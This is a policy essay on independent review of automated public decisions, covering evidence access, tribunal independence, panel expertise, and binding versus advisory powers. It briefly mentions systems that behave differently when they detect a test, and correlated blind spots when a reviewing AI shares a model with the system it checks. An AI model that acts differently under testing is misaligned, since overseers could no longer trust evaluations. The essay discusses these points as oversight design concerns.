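Those who think black-box access is usually enough point out that people are harmed by what a system does, whatever its code looks like. Stewart designed his test queries so companies would not have to reveal how their models work. In his cases, claimants succeeded in 56 of 58 finished disputes with partial access and 45 of 51 with full access. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms that American law protects from liability. Partial access was apparently enough to win or settle most cases, although the selection problems apply to this comparison too.

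Supporters of white-box access reply that a tester finds only the faults that the tests trigger. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* argues that without transparency nobody can audit public algorithms or identify their errors. Suppose a benefits program has a faulty rule for widows who also care for a disabled adult, which affects one applicant in 10,000. A reviewer who submitted 300 random test cases would have about a 3% chance of triggering the fault. Someone reading the code might find it in an afternoon. White-box access is also the better way to catch a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

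The evidence and access a reviewer needs probably depend on how the system works. For a program made of written rules, like BOSCO or the Australian aged-care tool, the code is readable and often decisive. Reading a machine-learning model is much less informative, because its behaviour depends on many numerical weights that have no obvious meaning individually. The reviewer would usually learn more from the training data, which can show that a group was missing or that past decisions were biased. The reviewer could also use the data to train alternative models and see whether they disagree about the person. Freiesleben and colleagues would accept such disagreement as a reason to reverse a decision.

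The AI Act has regulators try everything else before they examine source code, which is reasonable for a commercial machine-learning model. It makes less sense for rule-based software, where regulators could spend months testing for what they could have learned by reading a few pages of code. Either way, the reviewer should start by ordering that the code, model and data be preserved, because the old version may no longer exist if the reviewer decides a year later that white-box access is necessary.

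## Who should sit on a review body and what makes it legitimate

Access to every log and line of code is of little use if reviewers cannot interpret the evidence, or if a minister can dismiss them for reporting what they found. When people call a review body illegitimate, they can mean that it lacks legal authority, independence from the body that made the decision, competence to judge the evidence, or acceptance by the people affected.

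Competence, legal authority, independence and public acceptance do not always go together. The researchers whom OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face break-in were competent but had no legal authority. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the judges had authority and independence but still upheld a harsh rule for years. Many people accepted and paid their Robodebt bills, although the scheme was unlawful.

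*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that those who hold it use it rightfully. This definition helps predict whether people will cooperate, but by this definition alone, Robodebt was fairly legitimate until people learned how the department had calculated their debts. Abiri also argues that a body like Meta's Oversight Board can make content moderation fairer without showing why Meta should have so much power over public speech.

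### The European test for a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a dispute affects their civil rights, which include most welfare benefits. In *Campbell and Fell v. United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights said it judges independence by how members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body appears independent. Impartiality is a separate requirement, which a member fails by showing personal bias or by having a connection with the case that would give a reasonable observer grounds for doubt.

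A tribunal in this sense must be able to make binding decisions, so an ombudsman with only advisory powers does not qualify. A government may still use a decision-maker that fails this test if a court can later examine the disputed points properly.

*Tsfayo v. United Kingdom* (2006) shows when a later court hearing is not enough. A woman in London applied late for housing benefit and asked for backdated payments. A board of councillors did not believe her explanation for the delay, and their own council would have had to pay part of the money. The High Court could check whether the board had acted lawfully, but could not decide for itself whether she was telling the truth. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

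Disputes about automated decisions often depend on facts. If a woman says she moved house once and the city's database records four moves, a court that reviews only lawfulness will seldom decide which is correct. A European country that offered only internal review followed by this kind of judicial review would therefore risk breaching Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The Venice Principles

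The main European standard for ombudsmen is the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), known as the Venice Principles. The commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters. Its principles do not bind governments, and Australia is not a member of the Council, but they are useful for assessing the office that investigated the aged-care tool.

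| | Venice Principles | Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Preferably election by parliament with more than a simple majority, after a public call for candidates | The Governor-General appoints, on the government's advice |
| Term | Longer than the appointing body's own; preferably a single term of at least seven years | Up to seven years, with reappointment possible |
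| Removal | Only for incapacity or misconduct, with at least the majority needed for election | Mainly for misbehaviour or incapacity, at the request of both houses of parliament |
| Budget | Adequate and independent; no cut during the year unless other state institutions share it | An annual sum that the government proposes to parliament |
| Access | An enforceable right to all relevant documents and databases, even confidential ones | Power to demand documents and answers, but the Attorney-General can withhold some on public-interest grounds |

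The Australian rules on removing an ombudsman protect the office's independence well, but the rules on appointment protect it less well. An ombudsman who wants a second term needs the approval of a government he may have spent the first term criticising. A single long term would remove that pressure with few drawbacks.

### Who appoints the members and who pays them

The European Court of Human Rights allows ministers to appoint tribunal members, provided they follow the law and do not interfere afterwards. When Iceland set up a new appeal court in 2017, an expert committee ranked the candidates for its 15 posts. The justice minister replaced four of the top 15 with her own choices and did not adequately explain why. One of those four heard a man's appeal, and in 2020 the European court ruled that he had been denied a tribunal "established by law".

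Australia abolished its Administrative Appeals Tribunal partly because of how ministers had chosen its members. The attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, said in 2022 that the previous government had appointed as many as 85 former politicians, failed candidates, staff and other associates of the Liberal Party. The law that created the replacement tribunal requires members to be selected on merit. But they still serve fixed terms, so a government can decline to reappoint someone whose rulings it disliked.

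Election by parliament makes it harder for a government to choose a friendly reviewer, but the post may stay vacant if the parties cannot agree. This happened in Spain, where the ombudsman needs a three-fifths majority and an acting one ran the office from 2017 to 2021. A rule that keeps the outgoing holder in office until a successor is elected would at least prevent a vacancy.

A panel can be unfair even when each side of an industry has seats on it. In *Langborger v. Sweden* (1989), a tenant wanted to remove a clause from his lease that let the tenants' union negotiate his rent. The landlords' federation and the tenants' union had each nominated one of the four people hearing his case, and both organisations had an interest in keeping such clauses. The European Court of Human Rights found that he had good reason to doubt the nominees' impartiality. A board split equally between platforms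 and consumer groups could similarly be unfair to a user whose complaint threatened an arrangement that suited both.

Whoever controls a reviewer's budget can put pressure on the reviewer. The EU's border agency, Frontex, pays for its own fundamental rights officer. It budgeted nothing for fundamental rights activities in 2020, about €780,000 in 2021 and €2 million in 2022. The increase was welcome, but Frontex could also cut the budget.

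A compulsory levy on a whole industry, like the one that funds Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, gives any one firm much less influence than it would have if it funded the reviewer alone. When reviewers charge a fee for each case, their incentives depend on who chooses them as well as who pays. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform usually pays but the user picks the dispute body, so a body that wants more cases has some reason to please users. A trust fund, which Meta used for its Oversight Board, protects against a sudden cut, but someone eventually has to decide whether to refill it.

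### What weak tenure allows

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member American body that examines whether counterterrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and Trump fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). He also fired the third Democrat, which left the board with one member, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Members serve six-year terms, and LeBlanc had expected to stay until 2028, but no law expressly prevents the president from firing members, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

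LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ordered their reinstatement, reasoning that Congress had designed a nonpartisan expert board and could not have meant to let the president remove its members at will. Six weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Courts had occasionally inferred protection from removal where a statute did not mention it, but only for members of bodies that decide cases, whereas this board only analyses and advises. The case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence.

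By then the Supreme Court had made the members' position harder. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it ruled six to three that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The court held that the commission uses executive power, which the constitution gives to the president, when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies.

Under the two rulings, the decisions of an American review board that decides cases probably count as executive power. If so, Congress cannot protect the board's members from removal, even though courts have been willing to infer that boards of this kind are independent. Congress may still be able to protect the members of a board that only investigates and reports, because the Supreme Court left that question open. *The End of the Independent Agency*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley Austin, takes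 a similar view. But under the appeals court's reasoning, Congress would have to write the protection into the statute, which it did not do for the privacy board.

An American copy of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal would therefore be vulnerable, since that tribunal exercises the power of the official whose decision it reviews. Members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides disputes between federal employees and their agencies, have already lost their protection from being fired. An appeals court upheld the firing of one member in December 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear her case the day after *Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, so a court of that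 kind is the safer model for binding review.

The NTSB is harder to classify because it both investigates accidents and hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although the statute allows removal only for cause.

#### A board with one member

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still published a report in April 2026, the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), about a law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The report lists Williams as the board's only member. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden pointed out that she had worked in Trump's first administration and said that "no one should fall for it". A spokesperson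 replied that the board was following rules for working without a quorum, which the full board had adopted in October 2024.

No member with a different view was left to dissent, and Williams had seen what happened to her colleagues. Doubts about the board's independence therefore remain, even though it has the legal authority to publish staff reports. The staff may still have done careful work, and supporting the programme is a reasonable position.

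A president can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that departures had left the same board with one member and unable to conduct business. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or votes from both parties, before a board acts. These rules would prevent a lone member from speaking for the board, but they would also let a president stop it from acting by firing members, so Congress would need to add some protection for the staff's work.

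#### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection, because President Biden had created it by executive order. Its members came from government and from private companies such as Google. It investigated serious hacking incidents but could not compel evidence. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to American officials' email. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

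The inquiry stopped when the members left. The board had been competent enough to criticise one of the government's largest suppliers in detail, but no statute established it. An AI accident investigator set up by executive order would face the same risk.

### Judges, engineers and people affected

Judges know how to test conflicting evidence and write a decision that survives an appeal. But they may know little about software, and the Dutch childcare rulings show that they can share an agency's view of the law. Engineers can tell when a log is incomplete or a rerun used the wrong version, but they may be inclined to ask whether a system worked as its designers specified. Robodebt's software might have passed that test, because it calculated its averages correctly. In the aged-care cases, the most useful reviewer might be a geriatrician, because the dispute is about how much care a person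 needs.

Britain combines several kinds of knowledge in disability benefit appeals. A judge usually sits with a doctor and a third member who has personal experience of disability or has worked with disabled people. This member may realise that an applicant who managed to walk into the hearing room could spend the next day in bed.

The European test is whether a member has a personal bias or a connection with the case, and having a disability is neither. Critics still worry that people with such experience will favour applicants, but the risk is greater when an organisation nominates its own representative, as in *Langborger*. A review body can reduce this risk by recruiting people individually and barring them from cases that involve organisations they work for.

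Lay members are useful because an agency that cannot explain its system to them has probably not explained it to the people affected either. But they are also the members most likely to defer to colleagues, so on a panel with one lay member and two specialists, the specialists may in practice make the decisions.

#### Officers in military cases

In *Findlay v. United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held that a court martial was not an independent tribunal because the senior officer who brought the charges against a soldier had also chosen its members and appointed the prosecutor. He outranked all the members, and some were under his command. In *Cooper v. United Kingdom* (2003), the court accepted serving officers as members of a reformed court martial that had a civilian judge and safeguards against outside pressure.

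These rulings came from criminal trials and do not bind the United States, but they suggest sensible rules for an inquiry into a strike like the one on Minab. Serving officers could sit on it if they came from outside the chain of command, a civilian led it, and nobody under investigation had a say in their next promotion. Retired officers no longer need promotion, but some work for defence contractors, so an inquiry into targeting software should check who has paid them since they left.

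### Full technical members or appointed experts

The EU has several boards of appeal that combine lawyers and technical specialists. One of them hears appeals from companies that the European Chemicals Agency has ordered to carry out more safety tests. Its chair and one other member are legally qualified, and the third member is technically qualified. An appeal normally suspends the order, and the board can replace the agency's decision or send it back to the agency.

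The technical member allows the board to review scientific judgements more closely than a court does. EU courts usually overturn an agency's scientific judgement only if it contains an obvious error. In 2019 the EU's General Court held that this board must go beyond checking for obvious errors, because its members have the scientific qualifications to decide whether the agency's reasoning was wrong. An appellant with a good scientific argument therefore has a better chance before the board than in court.

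However, one specialist may not cover everything a panel needs to understand. The legal scholar Michał Krajewski has criticised EU lawmakers for assuming, for at least one board, that one technically qualified member would provide enough expertise. A panel on automated decisions with only one such member would have the same problem, because an expert in databases may know little about the statistics of a risk score. The European Patent Office, which is not an EU body, normally puts two technical members and one lawyer on its technical boards.

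The alternative is to appoint an outside expert for each case, as the Vienna court did in the dispute over a phone customer's credit rating. The panel can choose someone who knows the kind of system in dispute, and both sides can read and challenge the expert's report. But panel members may not know which questions to ask the expert, or may adopt a report they don't understand.

A technical expert who is a full member of the panel can correct other members' misunderstandings about the software during private discussions. But if the expert is wrong about how the software works, the parties may never hear the mistake and so cannot answer it. The panel should therefore tell the parties about any technical point that nobody raised at the hearing and let them respond before it rules. With that safeguard, a permanent technical member who can call in outside experts for unfamiliar systems seems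 better than relying on only a permanent member or only outside experts.

### Whether fair procedure makes people accept bad news

Much of the argument for hearings rests on the work of the American psychologist Tom Tyler. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about their dealings with the police and courts. Their views of those authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got what they wanted. In 1996 Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples from this field and found that fair procedure made the most difference when the outcome was bad.

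In an experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a scenario about an automated loan decision, and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and an explanation made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

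In 2022, a University of Melbourne team asked what kind of review people would want for an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. The two findings are compatible if people care more about having someone listen to them than about having someone supervise the system.

Other work suggests that good procedure can partly make up for the lack of a human reviewer. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which people rated legal proceedings before human and AI judges. People considered the human judges fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI proceedings included a hearing and a decision they could understand.

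The result itself can still outweigh all of this. In a 2020 experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues, nearly 600 online participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This had a larger effect on their ratings than being told the algorithm was very biased against some groups.

These experiments measured how fair people considered an imagined decision. No participant lost a home or had to repay a benefit, so the experiments are weak evidence that people would accept a real loss. They also don't show that a procedure is good if people like it. In a 1990 laboratory study, American students who could give their opinion only after the experimenter had made the decision still rated the procedure as fairer than students who could not speak at all did.

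An agency could keep people satisfied and appeals low by offering sympathetic hearings that never change anything. A review body should therefore not treat satisfaction scores or a low number of appeals as proof that it works. Checking a random sample of decisions would be a better test.

### Reviewers who use AI themselves

A review body with thousands of pages to read will be tempted to have a language model summarise them. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal rules out AI in its review decisions, according to *Administrative Review Tribunal*, a page on APS AI Tracker, a website that uses AI to compare versions of agencies' public statements. In June 2026 the tribunal disclosed that staff were trying out advanced features of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and it prohibited public AI tools. Since February the tribunal's members, who make the decisions, have no longer been on its list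 of people who must take AI safety training, which includes staff, contractors and consultants.

Keeping AI out of a review body's decisions is hard because it can influence members who never ask it what to decide. For example, if a staff member uses AI to summarise a case and the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, a panel member who relies on that summary may refuse the appeal. Using AI this way resembles decision support in the original agency.

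The risk is greater if the reviewer and the deciding body use the same model. Suppose a system gets 100 decisions wrong, and the reviewer's AI misses a fifth of such errors. If its weaknesses are unrelated to the first system's, it will catch about 80. If both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, it might catch only 10, and people would trust the other 90 wrong decisions more because they had passed review. METR had a version of this problem when it used an OpenAI model to study the conduct of OpenAI's agents.

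If a review body refuses to use AI, people may wait months while staff read everything. A reasonable compromise would let staff use AI to search and organise a file, preferably with a different model from the deciding body's. Panel members would still read the original documents on every disputed point. The panel would also keep the prompts and outputs with the case record and tell the parties what it had used, so that an applicant could point out, for example, that an AI summary had left out a doctor's letter.

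## Whether binding powers change what happens

A review body can have the right members and all the evidence it needs and still change nothing if the deciding body ignores it. Some people therefore want every review body to have binding powers. Others think that access to evidence, publicity and a duty to respond are enough to correct most mistakes, and that binding powers add little besides the involvement of lawyers.

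The Australian cases don't settle whether binding powers change what happens. The welfare department obeyed binding rulings against Robodebt in individual cases but kept the scheme running. The health department only "noted" the aged-care recommendation that would have cost it the most.

Organisations sometimes correct an error for everyone affected even when the reviewer can only give advice. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about government departments and the NHS in England, can only make recommendations. PHSO's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* describes a loan for students on courses that qualify them for university. The Student Loans Company should write off the loan when the student completes a degree, but a system error meant it often had not. Jennie Bradbury had asked the company for years to put this right. After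 she complained to the PHSO, the company wrote off all the outstanding loans, which affected around 4,000 students. A binding ruling in Bradbury's favour might have cancelled only her own loan.

The company had no good argument for keeping the money, since under its own rules the students no longer owed it. An agency is less likely to follow advice when it thinks its decision was right, or when correcting the mistake would be expensive.

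### How often organisations follow advice

Most advisory bodies publish a compliance rate. British examples include the PHSO and the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2025), which covers English councils and care providers. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) uses a stricter measure. Financial Institutions News' *Complaints Commissioner publishes Annual Report* gives figures for the official who reviews complaints about Britain's financial regulators. The table adds approximate figures for three bodies outside Britain.

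| Body and period | Rate | Share of what | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHSO, 2024–25 | 99.7% carried out | 1,159 recommendations closed during the year | The PHSO |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, 2024–25 | 99% carried out | Recommendations about adult social care, where it upheld 776 complaints | The ombudsman |
| Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, 2025–26 | 69% carried out on time | Recommendations due during the year | The ombudsman |
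| UK financial regulators' Complaints Commissioner, 2025–26 | 91% or 94% accepted | 34 recommendations | The Commissioner counted three refusals, the regulator two |
| European Ombudsman, around 2020 | About 80% answered positively | Proposals to EU institutions, including informal suggestions | The ombudsman |
| NTSB, since 1967 | A little over 80% acted on acceptably | Closed safety recommendations | The NTSB |
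| Meta's Oversight Board, 2021–25 | About 75% carried out or in progress | More than 300 policy recommendations | The Board |

These rates are not comparable. The Welsh bodies that missed their deadlines may have acted a month later, in which case the PHSO's method would count them as compliant. The PHSO made 1,274 recommendations in the year, but its rate leaves out any that are still open, so an organisation that delays does not count as a failure until the PHSO stops pursuing compliance and closes the case.

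Every row of the table uses the reviewer's own count, and where the regulator also kept a count, the two disagreed. The PHSO's figure would be hard to check against the government's records. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government does not centrally record the PHSO's recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026).

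### Why the rates are so high

The PHSO tries to "secure agreement to our recommendations ahead of issuing our final decision". This suits a complainant who mainly wants a quick apology. But a reviewer who finds out beforehand what an organisation will accept can have 99% of its recommendations accepted without ever changing the organisation's mind about anything important. The PHSO's deputy ombudsman offers the more flattering explanation that careful investigations persuade people. Both explanations are probably true, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

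Most of the remedies are also cheap. Of the 1,274 recommendations, 436 were for apologies and 353 for improvements to a service. Another 336 were for payments totalling £426,212, an average of about £1,270. A hospital trust would spend more than that on lawyers to contest a recommendation. An apology counts the same as a costly reform in these figures, as it does in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's.

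Compliance rates also cover very few complaints. Beyond The Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, records the objection that public bodies have "something of a green light" because the PHSO fully investigates only about 2% of complaints. In 2024–25, the PHSO made recommendations in 545 of the 37,454 cases it decided, or 1.5%. A slightly fairer figure is about 4%, which excludes the 24,625 people who had complained too early and had to go back to the organisation first.

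#### When "accepted" is not "done"

An organisation may do what the reviewer literally asked without correcting the injustice. In March 2024 the PHSO found that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had mishandled two safeguarding complaints. One came from Miss A, a trafficking victim who had been in a relationship with a charity's chair, and the other came from Mr U and concerned past sexual abuse. The commission reviewed both cases that November and considered it had complied. The PHSO disagreed, partly because the review of Miss A's case did not explain why the commission had found no misconduct.

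The commission went to court to argue that the PHSO could check only whether the reviews had taken place. Local Government Lawyer's *Charity Commission loses judicial review bid over Ombudsman plans to report failures* reports that in March 2026 a High Court judge refused to let the claim proceed, ruling that it had become academic and was unarguable anyway. According to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from Karl Banister, Deputy PHSO Ombudsman on the Special Reports* (2026), the court confirmed that the PHSO may judge whether a review has dealt with the injustice. The commission then agreed to appoint an independent reviewer.

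The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) used its strongest power, a special report to Parliament about an injustice that an organisation has not put right. It has done this only about a dozen times in the last decade. The report put pressure on the commission but did not order it to act, and two years after the original findings the complainants were still waiting for an adequate review.

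### The state pension age case

A British pension dispute shows what happens when advice is expensive to follow. A 1995 law raised the age at which women could draw the state pension from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010. The PHSO thought that the Department for Work and Pensions had publicised the change well enough until 2004. But officials then paid too little attention to research showing that people needed information about their own pension age, and did not start writing to the women affected until April 2009. The PHSO found that they should have started 28 months earlier.

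In its final report of March 2024, the PHSO concluded that six sample complainants had lost chances to make informed decisions and some sense of control over their lives, but had suffered no direct financial loss. It doubted that the department would pay, so it took the case straight to Parliament. It said it would have recommended £1,000 to £2,950 for each of the six, and that other women who suffered the same injustice should also get a remedy.

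Financial Reporter's *Government rejects WASPI compensation bid for second time* reports that 3.5 million women were affected and that the government estimated a flat-rate scheme would cost up to £10.3 billion. That maximum is about 24,000 times the total compensation the PHSO recommended for everyone else in 2024–25.

The government apologised in December 2024 but refused to pay compensation. The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) sued. Days before the trial, the government withdrew its decision because officials had not shown the minister a 2007 research report with evidence on whether people read and remembered unsolicited pension mailings. Ministers considered that evidence and refused again in January 2026 (UK Government, *Government's new decision*, 2026).

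The government mainly argued that most of the women already knew the pension age was rising, and that an earlier letter would not have changed what most of them did. It thought that establishing what each woman had known 20 years before would be impractical, and that paying everyone a flat rate would be unfair to taxpayers. The PHSO had accepted that some of the women suffered no injustice, so the government was right that a flat rate would pay some people who had lost nothing.

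This is a weaker reason for refusing the six women whose cases the PHSO had examined individually. The government paid them nothing because it would not set up a scheme for anyone else. Paying all six the maximum would have cost £17,700. Ministers presumably feared the precedent, since millions of other women could have asked why they were treated differently.

#### Reasons for rejecting a finding

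English law already has a rule that gives an ombudsman's findings more force than advice but less than a binding order. It comes from *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008). Tens of thousands of people had lost some or all of their company pensions when the schemes collapsed. The parliamentary ombudsman found that official leaflets had misled people about how safe those pensions were, and the minister rejected her finding.

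The Court of Appeal held that an ombudsman's findings do not bind a minister, but that a minister needs cogent reasons for rejecting one and cannot simply prefer his own view. It ruled that the minister in the case had no adequate reason for rejecting the finding about the leaflets. Recommendations differ from findings in that a minister who accepts that officials made a mistake and caused an injustice may still decline to pay for it, provided the refusal is rational. Councils have less freedom, because English courts normally expect a council that disputes a finding by the local government ombudsman to challenge it in court.

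The distinction matters in the pension age case because the government accepts that the letters were late but disputes the PHSO's approach to injustice. WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026) sets out the group's arguments in a new claim for judicial review. WASPI argues that the government has ignored one of the two injustices the PHSO found, the loss of autonomy, which a woman could suffer even if she could not have acted differently. This is a good point, though an earlier letter would not have given any autonomy to a woman who never opened it. WASPI also argues that ministers need cogent reasons for refusing the compensation as well as for disputing the injustice.

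By 17 August 2026 a judge had not yet decided whether the claim could go ahead. 101 MPs had signed a motion condemning the refusal (UK Parliament's *EDM (Early Day Motion) 263*, 2026), but such motions have no legal force. In October the government referred an MP to its January decision (UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026) and estimated the legal costs of the continuing case at about £120,000 plus VAT (UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality*, 2026).

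If WASPI won, the court could cancel the government's decision and make it reconsider, as the last case in effect did, but the win would not directly produce any money. The last case cost the group £364,506, of which it recovered £180,000, and led to a fresh decision with fuller reasons and the same result. The duty to give cogent reasons works best against a government that has none, so it will probably help less now that the government has had two attempts at giving them.

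Political change may affect outcomes more than legal powers do. Courts criticised the government's reasons for rejecting some of the ombudsman's findings about Equitable Life, an insurer that nearly collapsed in 2000. A new government agreed in 2010 to pay policyholders £1.5 billion, about a third of what it accepted they had lost.

### What legal force would add, and what it might cost

A binding ruling sets how much the agency must pay and by when, and a court can enforce it. The prospect of such a ruling also helps people whose cases never reach one, because an agency that expects to lose has a reason to settle. None of the 3.5 million women can use that prospect to press for a settlement.

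Opponents of binding powers reply that they would make organisations more defensive. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Australian employment department was slow to tell the Ombudsman about its unlawful cancellations, even though the Ombudsman could only give advice. NatWest did face a binding decision, but it had no record to offer. Poor record-keeping and embarrassment can make an organisation unhelpful whatever powers the reviewer has.

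Reviewers might also become more cautious if their decisions were binding. The PHSO was willing to put a monetary value on a loss of autonomy that caused no financial loss, which many judges would hesitate to do. But an advisory reviewer that wants a high compliance rate also has a reason to be cautious, so making its decisions non-binding does not eliminate the problem.

Appeals are a more serious drawback. If a ruling binds an agency, fairness requires some way to challenge it, but the agency can afford better lawyers than the person who complained. Kirkham (2021), in *The ombudsman, accountability and the courts*, examined reported British cases from 1978 to 2020. He concluded against a right of appeal, except for the Pensions Ombudsman, because in the few schemes that have one it tends to worsen the disadvantages complainants already face. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by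 allowing appeals only on points of law and making the agency pay both sides' costs.

I think the strongest objection to binding powers is democratic. Spending £10.3 billion on pension compensation means spending less on something else or raising taxes, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly but not an ombudsman. This objection is much weaker where Parliament has already decided. The law on student loans said who no longer had to pay, so an order to write off the loans would have carried out Parliament's decision. Binding powers are therefore easiest to justify when they enforce what existing law gives people. Advice suits new spending and changes in the law, including the power to override the aged-care tool, which no reviewer could have created by order.

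### Designs that split the powers

Some existing schemes attach binding duties to non-binding recommendations. In the United States, the transport secretary has 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board whether the department will carry out a recommendation, and must give reasons for refusing. Both the recommendation and the reply are public. Under this comply-or-explain duty, the department still makes the decision but has to respond. An English council that ignores the local government ombudsman may have to publish a statement in a local newspaper at its own expense.

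In Northern Ireland, if the ombudsman finds that a public body has caused an injustice, the person affected can in many cases ask a county court for compensation. People have seldom used this right, and it is hard to know how much it adds to compliance. Its supporters would say that public bodies comply because it exists, but ombudsmen in Britain, where complainants lack this right, report similar compliance on small sums.

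#### One fault under five designs

Suppose an update to a benefits system makes it count a single late wage payment as regular monthly income. The fault costs 6,000 people £100 a month each. One of them complains at the end of the first month, and the reviewer confirms the fault at the end of the fourth. The agency obeys orders but won't correct other people's payments or refund their losses unless it has to.

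| Design | What happens | Money still missing after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The agency declines it | £7,200,000 |
| Binding on the complainant's case | She gets her money back; the other 5,999 do not | £7,198,800 |
| The same, plus published reasons within 60 days | The agency refuses in public at the end of month 6 | £7,198,800, less whatever others then claim |
| The same, plus interim suspension from the end of month 2 | The reductions stop until the agency answers at the end of month 6 | £4,799,200, less whatever others then claim |
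| Binding for everyone affected | The agency repays everyone | Nothing, or £7,200,000 if an appeal is still holding up the order |

If the agency were cooperative, like the Student Loans Company, nobody would end up out of pocket under any of the designs. The designs would differ mainly in how long people had to wait.

If the agency is stubborn, a binding ruling for one person recovers £1,200 of the £7.2 million missing. Publishing reasons recovers nothing directly, but it lets the other 5,999 people learn that the agency knows about the fault. If half of them then brought claims and won, about £3.6 million would still be missing. Publicity and legal force can therefore recover more together than either can alone, which is often overlooked in arguments about which matters more.

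For that to work, the agency should have to send its reasons to the people affected instead of posting them on a website. The reviewer should also be able to apply the finding to later claims without a new hearing for each one, because hearing 3,000 claims separately could take years.

The agency's reasons for rejecting a finding also need to be tested. Otherwise it could meet the deadline by replying only that it had noted the finding. One option is to adopt the *Bradley* standard and make the agency go to court if it wants to reject a finding, as councils already must. WASPI had to raise hundreds of thousands of pounds from its supporters before a judge could examine the government's reasons. If the government had to bring the case instead, it would have to decide whether its reasons were worth defending.

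#### Stopping the harm in the meantime

Interim suspension halts a disputed practice before a final decision on whether it is wrong. Courts can order it, but applying takes time. In *OAJ & Ors, R (on the application of) v His Majesty's Treasury*, a High Court challenge over childcare support, the court refused a nurse interim relief. She renewed her request in September 2025, and a month later she was still waiting for the oral hearing the claimants had asked for. Most ombudsmen cannot order interim suspension, though the Dutch intelligence oversight body can order some cyber operations to stop.

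In the benefits example, suspension at the end of the second month reduces the amount claimants go without during the investigation from £2.4 million to £1.2 million. If the reviewer is wrong and the software was right, the agency will have overpaid £1.2 million by the time the reviewer reports. The sums are the same either way, so the decision depends on who would be harmed less by waiting for the money. Losing £100 a month may leave someone who lives on benefits unable to pay the rent, while a two-month delay will barely affect a government department.

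The order would have to be narrow. Switching off the whole system could stop everybody's payments, so the reviewer should suspend only the reductions that look wrong. The reviewer should also decide at the start whether people must repay the money if the agency wins, because otherwise thousands could face unexpected debts.

If a suspension ends as soon as the agency replies, as in the table, the agency has an incentive to refuse quickly. A better suspension would last until the reviewer or a court accepts the agency's reasons, with a fixed limit so that a slow reviewer cannot prolong it for years.

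### Which parts could apply to military decisions

A reviewer can't undo a strike, so a binding ruling for an individual could only be about money. Some governments already pay without admitting fault. A law could require such payments, at a fixed sum, whenever a reviewer found that a state's forces had killed a civilian. Families would still need some proof of who carried out the strike and who died. A government might also resist a scheme that paid people in a country it was fighting.

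A requirement to publish reasons within a deadline would be easier to adopt. A ministry could answer each finding in public and put classified details in an annex for legislators with clearance. The deadline should run from the strike or from the first credible report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon's report on the Minab school was reportedly almost finished for months, so a deadline that ran only from the report's completion would not have helped. Any extension should need the consent of someone outside the ministry.

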